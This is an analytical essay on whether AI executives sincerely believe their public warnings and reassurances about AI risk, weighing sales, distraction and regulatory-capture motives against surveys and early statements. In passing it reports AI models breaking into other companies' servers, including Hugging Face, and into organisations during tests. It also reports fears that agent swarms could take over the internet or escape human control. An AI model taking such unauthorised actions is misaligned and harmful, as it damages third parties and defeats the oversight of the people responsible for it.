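# Do AI company leaders believe what they say about safety, and do they understand the policy their judgements depend on?

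## What do AI leaders say about safety, and what would make it sincere?

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write software, hold conversations and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The best known, with their chief executives, are OpenAI (Sam Altman), which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic (Dario Amodei), which makes Claude; Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis); Meta (Mark Zuckerberg); and xAI (Elon Musk). Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that much of the industry uses but is not itself a frontier AI company.

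All of them speak publicly about whether AI is dangerous, and several have said that it could wipe out humanity. They also make their money from AI, so listeners have reason to ask whether they mean what they say. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's talk of risk draws accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself instead of the public. Huang, who plays down the danger, invites the same suspicion. In *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, Hong (2026) points out that Nvidia's market value has jumped alongside demand for AI.

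### Four kinds of safety claim

A safety claim is a public statement about AI risk by a company or its leaders. It can be a warning or a reassurance. In September 2023 Musk told US senators there was "some chance – above zero" that AI would kill everyone, according to a survey of leaders' statements up to mid-2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in October 2024 that worries about an existential threat were "complete B.S."

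Some safety statements are commitments about what the speaker will do. In September 2026, Altman said OpenAI would give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, matching a promise by Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Other statements are proposals for what governments should do. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asks for something like the US aviation regulator, with outside testers examining the most powerful models and the government able to block a release that presented unacceptable risks.

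A sincere warning or reassurance requires believing it, a sincere commitment requires intending to carry it out, and a sincere policy proposal requires wanting the law to pass. An executive could therefore believe a warning but not intend to keep a promise made in the same document. *We Must Pace the Frontier* contains a warning, a commitment and a policy proposal, and a reader might reasonably trust one of them more than another.

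It also matters who is speaking, because people at the same company may believe different things. The question "does Google believe it?" therefore has no single answer. The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind's leaders regularly discuss extreme risks in interviews, while its corporate communications rarely do. Sundar Pichai, who runs the parent company, Google, said in February 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out. At xAI, Musk has warned of extreme risk for years, but the company itself publishes nothing about it.

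### From one sentence in 2023 to the quarrel of September 2026

The usual starting point is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence released in May 2023. It states that the world should make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", as it does with nuclear war and pandemics. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, including Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. An announcement from the same day, *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs Top Academics*, also lists executives from Microsoft and Google and notes that Meta was absent. The sentence gives no probability, date or remedy, so people with very different estimates of the danger could all sign it.

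The leaders soon disagreed about what to do. Altman urged the Senate in 2023 to set up federal licensing and external audits, but two years later he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. Pichai made his remark about missing out at the Paris AI summit. Anthropic called the same summit a "missed opportunity" because it thought the discussion lacked urgency.

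Amodei's earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, was about the good that AI could do. Amodei (2026) turned to its dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, and wrote that the world was considerably closer to real danger than in 2023. He also rejected "doomerism", said he was not claiming certainty or even likelihood, and asked for only limited rules until there was stronger evidence. *Policy on the AI Exponential* went further and called for mandatory testing because the risks were now "clearly here".

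In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. Within days, Anthropic said that three of its models had hacked into three organisations during tests. Meta reported a similar case in August. Veiga (2026) recounts in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* that an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in early September, putting the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at 10 per cent.

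In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, and set out a three-step plan for doing so. His most specific fear was that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents like the one in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace itself. He wrote that weekend that development need not stop, but "it should be slower than it otherwise could be" (ABC11, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026). Musk posted "Dario is right." Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, counted three chief executives calling for a global slowdown, but this reads a good deal into Musk's post, in which he proposed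 no measure and made no commitment.

Huang responded over the following fortnight. He told CBS that there was a "0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) quoted him calling forecasts of doom "hurtful", and a day later *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'* (Ruberry, 2026) reported him saying that such fears are not grounded in science. President Trump and the Chinese authorities also dismissed the warnings as fearmongering, according to *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026). But Trump conceded that some regulation was needed, and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping had warned in July about AI escaping human control.

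The two camps disagree less than the headlines suggest. The 2030 date that Huang rejected came from an Anthropic whistleblower, while Amodei's near-term fear was of enormous economic damage. The internet could be hijacked in 2027 and the world could still survive 2030. Huang also called concerns about safety legitimate and said companies should put engineering effort into safety.

### Sincere, true, candid, resolute

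A speaker is sincere if they believe what they say, whether or not it is true. Huang may be fully convinced of his estimate of zero and still be wrong, and someone who warned of catastrophe only to impress investors might turn out to be right. Nobody can yet check who is right. Veiga reports that there is no widely accepted estimate of when an AI catastrophe might happen or how likely it is, and the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which drew on more than 100 independent experts, calls the likelihood, nature and timing of losing control "unusually ambiguous". That ambiguity makes a flat zero hard to defend, but it doesn't show that the person who said it was lying.

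What sincerity requires also depends on how strong the claim is. Almost anyone can sincerely say that the chance of disaster is above zero, even someone who puts it at one in a billion and ignores it. In 2024 Musk put the chance at 10 to 20 per cent, which commits him to much more, and a listener can ask whether he acts as if he believes it.

Candour means saying all one knows. An executive who believes her own announcement that safety tests found nothing alarming is sincere, but she isn't candid if she leaves out that her team skipped the hardest tests. Complete silence is the extreme case of withholding, and it can have causes unrelated to belief. The Chinese developer DeepSeek and its leaders do not discuss extreme risks at all, but the Future of Life Institute cites a report that Beijing told the company not to engage with the media without approval. The views of its founder, Liang Wenfeng,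 on the risk of extinction are unknown.

Resolve means acting on what one believes. Smokers who know that cigarettes kill are sincere in that belief but have too little resolve to quit. Philosophers call this *akrasia*, or weakness of will. Conduct is therefore imperfect evidence of belief, because someone who fails to act on a warning may not believe it or may lack resolve.

Speakers can also go wrong in several ways, only some of which are insincere. Lying is saying something one believes is false so that others will accept it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* distinguishes lying from indifference to truth. A liar has to pay attention to the truth to lead people away from it. Frankfurt's bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true and chooses words for their effect, so some of what a bullshitter says may well be true.

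The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has accused Altman of bullshitting, in the everyday sense of the word. An interviewer had asked Altman why the world should trust OpenAI to do the right thing. In *Sam Altman says trust me*, Marcus (2026) took a long pause in the reply as a sign that Altman was working out how to bullshit his way to the end of the sentence. The pause is weak evidence, because people also pause when they want to answer a hard question properly. Marcus prefers the answer Altman gave to much the same question three years earlier, which was "You shouldn't." He is also skeptical of the warnings, calling talk of AI attacking humanity speculation, and he thinks Huang's confidence that companies will police themselves is naive.

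Self-deception is harder to classify. A self-deceived person believes something because he wants it to be true, and protects that belief from evidence he would take seriously on any other subject. This usually happens through motivated reasoning, the habit of weighing evidence towards a welcome conclusion. He is sincere by the definition above, because he believes what he says, but he is at fault for how he came to believe it. Honest error involves no such fault, because the speaker weighed his evidence fairly but had too little or was misled by it.

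### An executive who says "this could kill us all"

Huang told CBS that it made no sense for the people building the technology to warn of the end of the world, so "they must be doing it for ulterior reasons". That inference is natural but leaves out a lot, as an invented case shows. The head of a frontier AI company tells a conference, "This could kill us all," and the next morning approves the largest training run in her company's history.

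She may be lying because frightening talk makes her product sound powerful. Or she may never have formed a view, and repeat the line because conference audiences like it. Huang's inference applies in both cases.

But she may also believe that building makes the danger smaller. Suppose she puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent if her company stays out and leaves the field to careless rivals, and at 8 per cent if it takes part. She can then say the sentence sincerely and still build, to reduce the risk by two percentage points. Amodei's own defence is roughly similar. He argues that holding back would deprive people of the benefits or hand AI to authoritarian powers, that building too fast would be reckless, and that Anthropic looks for a middle way. The weakness of this argument is that nobody can measure either probability. If her company's entry makes everyone else hurry, the true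 chance of catastrophe if it takes part might be 12 per cent.

She might accept the risk. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and a person who expects that much good might run a risk of several per cent to get it, whether or not the other eight billion people involved would agree. She might think she ought to stop but lack the resolve. Or she might have talked herself into believing in the two percentage points because otherwise she would have to give up the company.

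Her words are the same in every case. What would differ is the evidence around them:

| State of mind | Her private papers | Her message to different audiences | If all her rivals agreed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds to reduce the danger | Agree with the speech | Stays the same | She stops |
| Accepts the gamble | Agree, and weigh the benefits against the risk | Stays the same | She probably carries on |
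| Lacks resolve | Agree, with regret | Stays the same | She stops, relieved |
| Lies | Contradict the speech | Stays the same only where listeners compare notes | She looks for an excuse |
| Does not care whether it is true | Contain no settled view | Changes to suit the room | She does whatever pays |
| Deceives herself | Agree with the speech | Stays the same | She finds a new reason to carry on |

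Private documents are the best evidence that an executive is lying, but they are nearly useless for detecting self-deception, because a self-deceived executive writes the same things in her diary as she says on stage. Detecting self-deception would require watching whether she demands more proof for unwelcome findings than for welcome ones. An executive who is honestly mistaken, by contrast, changes her mind when she learns the fact she was missing.

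Changes in what leaders say are just as hard to interpret. Altman supported licensing in 2023 and called it "disastrous" in 2025, which could reflect indifference to the truth or a real change of mind. Amodei's position has changed too. He now says that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that he wants a slower pace in 2026 because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because of the Hugging Face incident. These reasons are still statements rather than actions, but they are better than none because they refer to dated events, so outsiders can check whether the events happened and whether they bear on his conclusion.

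Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing if it is false. A costly signal is an act that reveals a belief because someone without the belief would be less willing to do it. Amodei seems aware of the difference, since *Policy on the AI Exponential* promises substantial money for Anthropic's proposals and describes them as first steps "to signal our seriousness". The promise about evaluators could become a stronger signal. Constantin reports that Anthropic's version gives outsiders desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. A company that was bluffing about safety would not want such people in the building. OpenAI gave up very little when Altman made a matching promise, and it starts to give something up only when the evaluators arrive. Altman did say that pacing would have downsides worth accepting, but the benefit he named in Bloomberg's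 *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) was continued confidence that American companies are developing AI responsibly, which an executive with no fear of AI might also want.

Reassurances are harder to test by comparing words with conduct. Huang says that the world is not about to end, and he sells chips, so his words and conduct agree. But a chip seller who was privately terrified, or who had never thought about the matter, might say and do the same. The conduct of leaders who warn about AI at least conflicts with their words, which gives an investigator something to explain. How much their warnings reveal then depends on whether issuing them hurts or helps their companies.

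## Do warnings of catastrophe serve the companies?

Critics have offered three explanations for the warnings that don't assume the people giving them fear AI. The warnings might advertise the product by implying that it is very powerful. They might draw attention away from the harm AI already does. Or they might lead to rules that established companies can comply with but newcomers can't. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) lists and rejects all three explanations, and considers the one about rules the most popular.

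### Advertising, distraction and capture

Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes the best case that warnings of catastrophe work as advertising. Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that because AI is very expensive and its business model is still speculative, investors have to believe they are buying into the most powerful technology in history. In his view, nothing makes AI sound more powerful than the claim that it could cause extinction, which also implies that it can handle routine office work.

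Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, thinks AI companies warn of catastrophe to draw attention away from present harms. He heads journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, and he compares the companies with tobacco firms. In December 1953 the heads of several US cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives do the reverse and flood the public with warnings of dangers that haven't happened yet. In early 2023 politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. Open letters about losing control of civilisation and about extinction followed. By September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating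 the extinction warning, and seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that the companies had designed in the US. Kayser-Bril thinks the talk of catastrophe made present harms look small and let the companies claim that only they could control the technology they had built.

Regulatory capture worries people on the right and the left. In The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), the conservative columnist Erick Erickson gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, the US agency that regulated airlines. The airlines gained control of it, and in 40 years it never approved a new trunk carrier, an airline flying the main routes. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) accuses the AI companies of wanting antitrust law suspended so that they can form a cartel. That charge has some force, because antitrust law is partly meant to stop competitors from agreeing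 to hold back their products. On the left, in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to write the solution.

Rules that apply equally to every company can still shut out smaller rivals. Suppose safety testing costs every developer $50 million a year. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on testing, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend all of it.

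If one of these accounts were the main reason for the warnings, it ought to show in who gives them, when, and to which audience:

| Account | Who should warn | When | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Anyone whose sales depend on faith in AI, chipmakers included | Before fundraising, product launches and stock market listings | Investors and business customers |
| Distraction | Companies under attack for harm that AI does now | When laws against that harm are close | Lawmakers and journalists |
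| Regulatory capture | The leading developers, but not those trying to catch up | While governments are drafting rules | Lawmakers, with support for binding rules |

### The executives who don't warn

In December 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely examined who was warning of AI catastrophe in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, published in Obsolete. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms, and all nine had beaten the US stock market since the release of ChatGPT. If warnings helped sell AI, the heads of these firms would be expected to warn the most. Yet Musk was the only current head of a large technology firm who had explicitly said that AI threatened humanity's existence.

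Most of the others dismissed the idea. Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called it "overhyped" in 2018, and Huang told The New Yorker in 2023 that AI was no different from how microwaves work. A few were less consistent. Satya Nadella of Microsoft called runaway AI "a real problem" in February 2023 but said that June that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI, according to quotations Lovely collected for Obsolete. Pichai conceded that humanity might someday lose control of AI.

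This is good evidence that warnings don't serve the technology industry as a whole, but weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon have large, established businesses to protect from regulators, whereas a young company that needs enormous sums may gain more by making its work sound momentous.

But Lovely also found that the young companies' leaders became calmer as their companies grew. In January 2023 Altman described his worst case for AI as "lights out for all of us". That November he said he didn't think humanity would go extinct and expected "the best world ever". Amodei put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent in October 2023. A year later he declined to give a number and said the last thing anyone should want was to slow down. If alarm attracted capital, they would have had good reason to keep sounding it. Lovely thinks that investors,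 lawyers and regulators pushed them to sound less alarmed.

Both men began warning of catastrophe again in September 2026, with their companies' stock market listings still ahead. A wish to advertise could explain the warnings that month, but it doesn't easily explain the calmer tone of 2024. Amodei's own explanation was that models had begun breaking into other companies' computers. That explains the new warnings at least as well as advertising does, though it doesn't explain why he sounded calmer in 2024 than in 2023.

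### What they tell each audience

Serazio's own research complicates his argument. He studied more than seventy commercials for AI and found that they emphasised themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, showing AI doing tasks like organising a book club. A warning like Amodei's has two parts, that AI is powerful and that its makers may fail to control it, and only the first helps sell it. The second gives a business that wants help with its email good reason to avoid the product, because it doesn't want software that breaks into other people's servers.

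Investors may care more about how much is at stake than about reliability. Yet Lennard (2026) acknowledges in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that AI stocks fell in the days around the September warnings. This is only weak evidence that the warnings put investors off, since share prices fall for many reasons and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded at the time.

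Altman's testimony to the US Senate in May 2023 is evidence against the distraction account. He signed the one-sentence statement on extinction that same month, and the hearing gave him an opportunity to draw lawmakers' attention away from present harms. He instead listed privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic effects, and did not mention extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point this out in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, part of the online supplement to their book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They take it as a sign that the companies routinely play down the danger.

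In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested whether apocalyptic warnings about AI distract the public from its present harms. Across experiments with 10,800 people, participants who were shown the warnings remained just as alert to harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, and still ranked those harms as the more pressing concern. Hoes said in the University of Zurich's announcement of the results that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

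Kayser-Bril could fairly reply that his evidence concerns politicians, and that their time is more limited than the public's capacity for worry. A parliament that spends a month on extinction has a month less for deepfakes. But von der Leyen's speech shows only that one event followed another, and Lovely reports that lobbyists tried and failed to keep general-purpose models such as ChatGPT out of the AI Act. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that the executives ever agreed on a plan. He thinks they more likely noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

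Lennard says the executives' warnings are convenient whether or not they mean them. She finds the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. The timing fits sincere alarm just as well, because the warnings also came within days of Coxon's resignation and in the same summer as the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Do the companies want to be regulated?

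Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which Lovely describes as the first real attempt to impose binding AI safety rules in the US. A company that hoped to shut out its rivals through regulation would be expected to support such a bill. Altman said in November 2023 that current models didn't need heavy regulation and that the next couple of generations probably wouldn't either. A company gives up very little by asking for strict rules on machines that nobody has built, and doing so looks more like an attempt to delay regulation than to capture it.

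Anthropic fits the capture account better, because it now asks for mandatory testing. Even so, a rule that covers only the most capable models applies first to the companies that make them. Whether it also keeps other companies out depends on details such as what the tests cost and who can grant an exemption.

Some of the people who want limits on AI are also unlikely allies for a cartel. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing AI development. One of them was John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, which is much younger than OpenAI and which a cartel of incumbents would presumably want to exclude. In 2023 Lina Khan, whose job was to restrain large companies as chair of the Federal Trade Commission, a US antitrust agency,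 put the chance that AI would kill everyone at about 15 per cent.

If the companies were seeking regulatory capture, their plan was going badly by the autumn. The Trump administration rejected the calls for a slowdown, as Hendrix (2026) reports in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*. That failure doesn't rule out an intent to capture regulation, and regulation could concentrate the industry even if nobody intended it. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence leads to decisions that make AI less transparent and leave it in fewer hands. That would be a strong reason to examine Anthropic's proposals closely, but it would not show that Anthropic's fear is fake.

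### Researchers with nothing to sell

Alexander's first reply to all three accounts is that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. He points to two of the three scientists known as the "godfathers of AI". Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the technology and put the chance that it would destroy humanity at 10 to 50 per cent. Yoshua Bengio turned to activism the same year. LeCun, the only one of the three who now runs an AI company, is not worried. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit, said in September 2026 that he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

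The survey that Alexander cites matters more than a few famous names, which anyone can pick. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, carried it out in 2024 and describes it in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The respondents had all published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals, and Alexander says that most were academics with no company affiliation. In answer to one question, more than half put the chance that AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" at 10 per cent or more. 72 per cent wanted research on AI safety to have higher priority.

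People who are frightened of AI may be more likely to fill in such a survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds to this concern with details of the 2023 round, which used very similar methods. The organisers wrote to every author they could reach from six leading conferences and journals, about 20,000 people. They paid participants, and the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". About 15 per cent replied. The organisers randomly varied the wording of the extinction question between respondents so they could see whether small changes affected the answers.

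The wording of the question affected the answers somewhat. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. For the wording quoted above, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is so much higher because a minority gave very high numbers.

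Respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5 per cent. AI Impacts rightly takes this to show that campaigners did not drive the result. It also means part of the sample was guessing about a subject that had come up "in conversation a few times" at most. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, asks readers to treat the figures as rough estimates.

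*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), another large survey, found less alarm. It asked 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024 to name, in their own words, the one thing that most worried them about AI. About 3 per cent named existential risk, compared with 11 per cent for malicious use and 9 per cent for misinformation. Of those surveyed, 87 per cent thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. O'Donovan and colleagues object to AI Impacts' method because it treats researchers as if their expertise let them predict the future.

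The two surveys conflict less than they seem to. A researcher can put extinction at 5 or 10 per cent and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. O'Donovan's sample was also less complete, since only about 4 per cent of the people who got an invitation ended up in the analysis. Both surveys predate the incidents of 2026. By November of that year, more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026).

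O'Donovan found that researchers who worked in companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI. If a company salary inclined people to talk up the danger, these researchers should have been less likely to say so.

Thousands of researchers with no company to promote take the danger seriously, so it would not be strange if Altman and Amodei did too. This answers Huang's argument that people who build AI could only be warning about it for ulterior reasons. It doesn't prove that either man is sincere, because someone who profits from a warning may give it without having looked at the evidence, even when the warning is correct.

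### Reassurance pays as well

People who play down the danger also have something to gain. If the public believes that AI is safe, governments have less reason to restrict it and customers less reason to hesitate. Zuckerberg seems to have seen this early. He invited Musk to dinner in 2014 to persuade him to stop talking about superintelligence, and according to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which Lovely quotes, he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. He also brought along researchers who argued that Musk was wrong about the technology, so he may have been both protecting his company and saying what he believed.

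In September 2026 attacks on the warnings became much louder, and perhaps much more organised. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from dozens of accounts on X, and sorted them into nine lines of attack. Some posts called safety advocates a "doomer cult", others tied them to the "woke left", and others argued that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine lines of attack rose sharply immediately after Coxon resigned on 8 September.

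Many of the loudest accounts had links to the industry or the government. Johnston names Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, two industry-affiliated political groups; Alliance for the Future, which opposes regulation and doesn't disclose its donors; and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that funds some of this political work. The White House joined in, and Trump wrote that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX".

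Johnston's evidence shows that people with money in AI helped to spread the backlash, but it is weaker evidence that they coordinated it. He searched for accounts that promoted this message, and accounts that agree will often react to the same news in the same week without a plan. He also found heavy posting by commentators with no known ties to the industry, including some on the left who regard the warnings as hype. He grants that well-funded groups are also working hard to publicise the risks.

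So Huang says Anthropic profits if people believe its message, and critics can say the same of Andreessen Horowitz. That profit doesn't show whether either firm believes what it says.

### Useful and believed

When he resigned, Coxon wrote that people in the industry really do think AI could kill everyone, and that "this is not a marketing stunt". Serazio replies that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, and that it can help sell the product whether or not the speaker intends it to.

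He is right about that, which makes his argument more plausible but less damaging. An insurance agent earns commissions by telling homeowners that houses burn down, and he also believes it. If Serazio claims only that warnings help sales, Amodei could agree with the whole article and still be sincere.

An example shows how much a motive should lower our trust in a warning. Suppose that 50 of 100 executives believe AI could be catastrophic and 50 don't. When warnings don't help sales, 30 believers give one, and so do 5 disbelievers who want attention. Someone who hears a warning can then be 86 per cent confident that the speaker means it, because 30 of the 35 do. If warnings start to help sell software, and 40 believers and 25 disbelievers now give them, that confidence drops to 62 per cent. If the reward grows until all 100 give warnings, it drops to 50 per cent, the same as for an executive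 picked at random.

A strong motive can make a warning worthless as evidence of belief, but it can't by itself make the warning evidence of disbelief. For that to happen, disbelievers would have to warn more often than believers. This is possible if believers fear sounding like cranks. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces posts in which Coxon says that executives choose calmer words for the press than they use in private. But then the executives who sound calm would be hiding fear, which isn't what the critics have in mind. The same reasoning applies to Huang's reassurances, since he sells chips and has a motive to reassure.

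The most concrete motive suggested for these warnings is a stock market listing. Serazio wrote on 9 October that OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering listings that could be worth a trillion dollars, and Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October, according to Fortune. A listing lets founders, employees and early investors sell shares to the public. Because the share price depends on what buyers expect the company to earn, an executive whose company is about to list wants its technology to seem world-changing.

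The same executive has strong reasons not to say that development should slow down, that governments should be able to block new models, or that AI agents might soon do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Amodei had said all of these things by the middle of September, weeks before the filing. If he was writing for future shareholders, he gave them several reasons not to buy alongside one reason to buy. The listing also can't explain the warnings he made before the company existed, which Alexander traces back to 2013.

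## What do early statements, internal records and insiders reveal?

An executive with a motive to mislead the public has less reason to mislead her colleagues, and she didn't have that motive before she had a company to promote. Outsiders can therefore compare her public statements with her private and earlier ones. An executive who tells the Senate that AI could kill everyone and tells her board that the idea is silly is deceiving one of them. If she was already worried about it as a student, her worry didn't begin as a way to raise the company's share price.

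### What ExxonMobil's scientists forecast

Research on the oil company ExxonMobil shows how much this kind of comparison can reveal. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) collected 32 internal documents from 1977 to 2002 and 72 scientific papers by the company's researchers. Twelve of these contained a total of 16 forecasts of global temperature, most of them from models that the company's scientists had built or run. Supran and his colleagues then compared each forecast with the actual temperatures up to 2019.

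Between 63 and 83 per cent of the forecasts were accurate, depending on how they are counted. Of the 16 individual forecasts, 10 matched the measured rate of warming. If each graph or table is counted once, however many scenarios it contained, 10 of 12 matched. On average the company's scientists expected 0.20°C of warming per decade, give or take 0.04°C, while academic and government models from the same era averaged 0.19°C.

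The researchers also gave each forecast a skill score. A perfect forecast scores 100 per cent, and one less accurate than assuming no warming scores below zero. The company's own models averaged 72 per cent when judged on temperature over time. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 per cent on the same test.

ExxonMobil's leaders said publicly that nobody could make such forecasts. Lee Raymond, then chief executive, wrote in 2000 that the science was not good enough for "reasonable predictions". His successor, Rex Tillerson, called climate models "not competent" in 2013. Two years later he said that we don't really know how the climate would differ between carbon dioxide levels of 450 and 600 parts per million. A 1982 forecast by Exxon's scientists implied a difference of about 1.3°C.

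This comparison works well because the private and public statements are about the same quantity, and later temperature measurements showed which was right. It is better evidence about the company than about any individual. Exxon circulated the 1982 forecast widely among its managers, but that doesn't prove Tillerson had read it, or believed it, three decades later. Two of the three researchers have also given expert help in lawsuits against oil companies, though anyone can check their arithmetic against the archive.

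ExxonMobil's leaders were calm about climate change in public while their scientists were alarmed in private. If AI leaders were exaggerating the danger, they should sound alarmed in speeches but relaxed in internal memos. AI companies' internal records can show whether leaders say the same thing in private, but not whether they are right, because nobody can measure the risk of extinction.

### Amodei before Anthropic

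Amodei was discussing the dangers of AI before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. On 27 October 2013 he took part in a discussion with Yudkowsky and others about strategy at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence. The written version is 62 pages long. Alexander points out that Amodei did not work in the technology industry at the time, so he had no product to advertise and no rivals he might want regulated. His taking part shows that he took the danger seriously, but not how likely he thought it was.

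In July 2017 Amodei, then an employee of OpenAI, described his job on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. "I mainly work on safety," he said. The safety team was him and Paul Christiano, with a third person about to join. He feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety to be first, and he hoped they could be made to cooperate when more of them saw how powerful AI was.

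He was trying to build a team and might have wanted to hire some of the listeners, so he had a small reason to make the work sound important. But the fear he described in 2017 is close to the one behind his 2026 call for a slower pace.

Early statements are weaker evidence about what someone believes now, because people change their minds. Altman said in the magazine profile *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?* that as a younger man he had feared AI would surpass humanity, colonise the universe and leave people the solar system as a nature reserve. "And that now strikes me as so naive," he said. Amodei could have changed his mind in a similar way without announcing it, but he kept returning to the subject, including in a job where doing so was unpopular, which is some evidence that he didn't.

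### A plan to cooperate and a plan to sell

According to The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation of Altman's honesty, Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser in 2017. Hedley gave OpenAI's executives a presentation on how to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race. One possibility was a coalition of AI labs that would eventually work with an international body like NATO.

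Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders and now its president, didn't see how this would help the company beat its competitors. In the passage Alexander quotes, Hedley says Brockman kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

Brockman then proposed nearly the opposite, according to the New Yorker's account as relayed in PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*. OpenAI would play world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps by getting them to bid for its technology. Staff called this the "countries plan". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is safest for itself and all end up worse off. Every country would need to pay because it would be dangerous to be the one that hadn't.

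OpenAI calls this description "ridiculous" and says people only "batted around" ideas for encouraging cooperation between nations. The New Yorker, which says it reviewed documents from the time, reports that executives liked the plan and dropped it only after employees talked of quitting. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had already said on a podcast that he had heard of such a scheme "from multiple people", as Al-Sibai reported, but he and the New Yorker may have relied on the same sources.

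Hedley was recalling events from nine years before, and he owed his job to Amodei, who later left to found a rival company. Clark works for that rival now. Those are reasons to doubt the details, particularly what Brockman said in a meeting. The plan is harder to dismiss altogether, because there are documents and OpenAI itself admits to some discussion of it.

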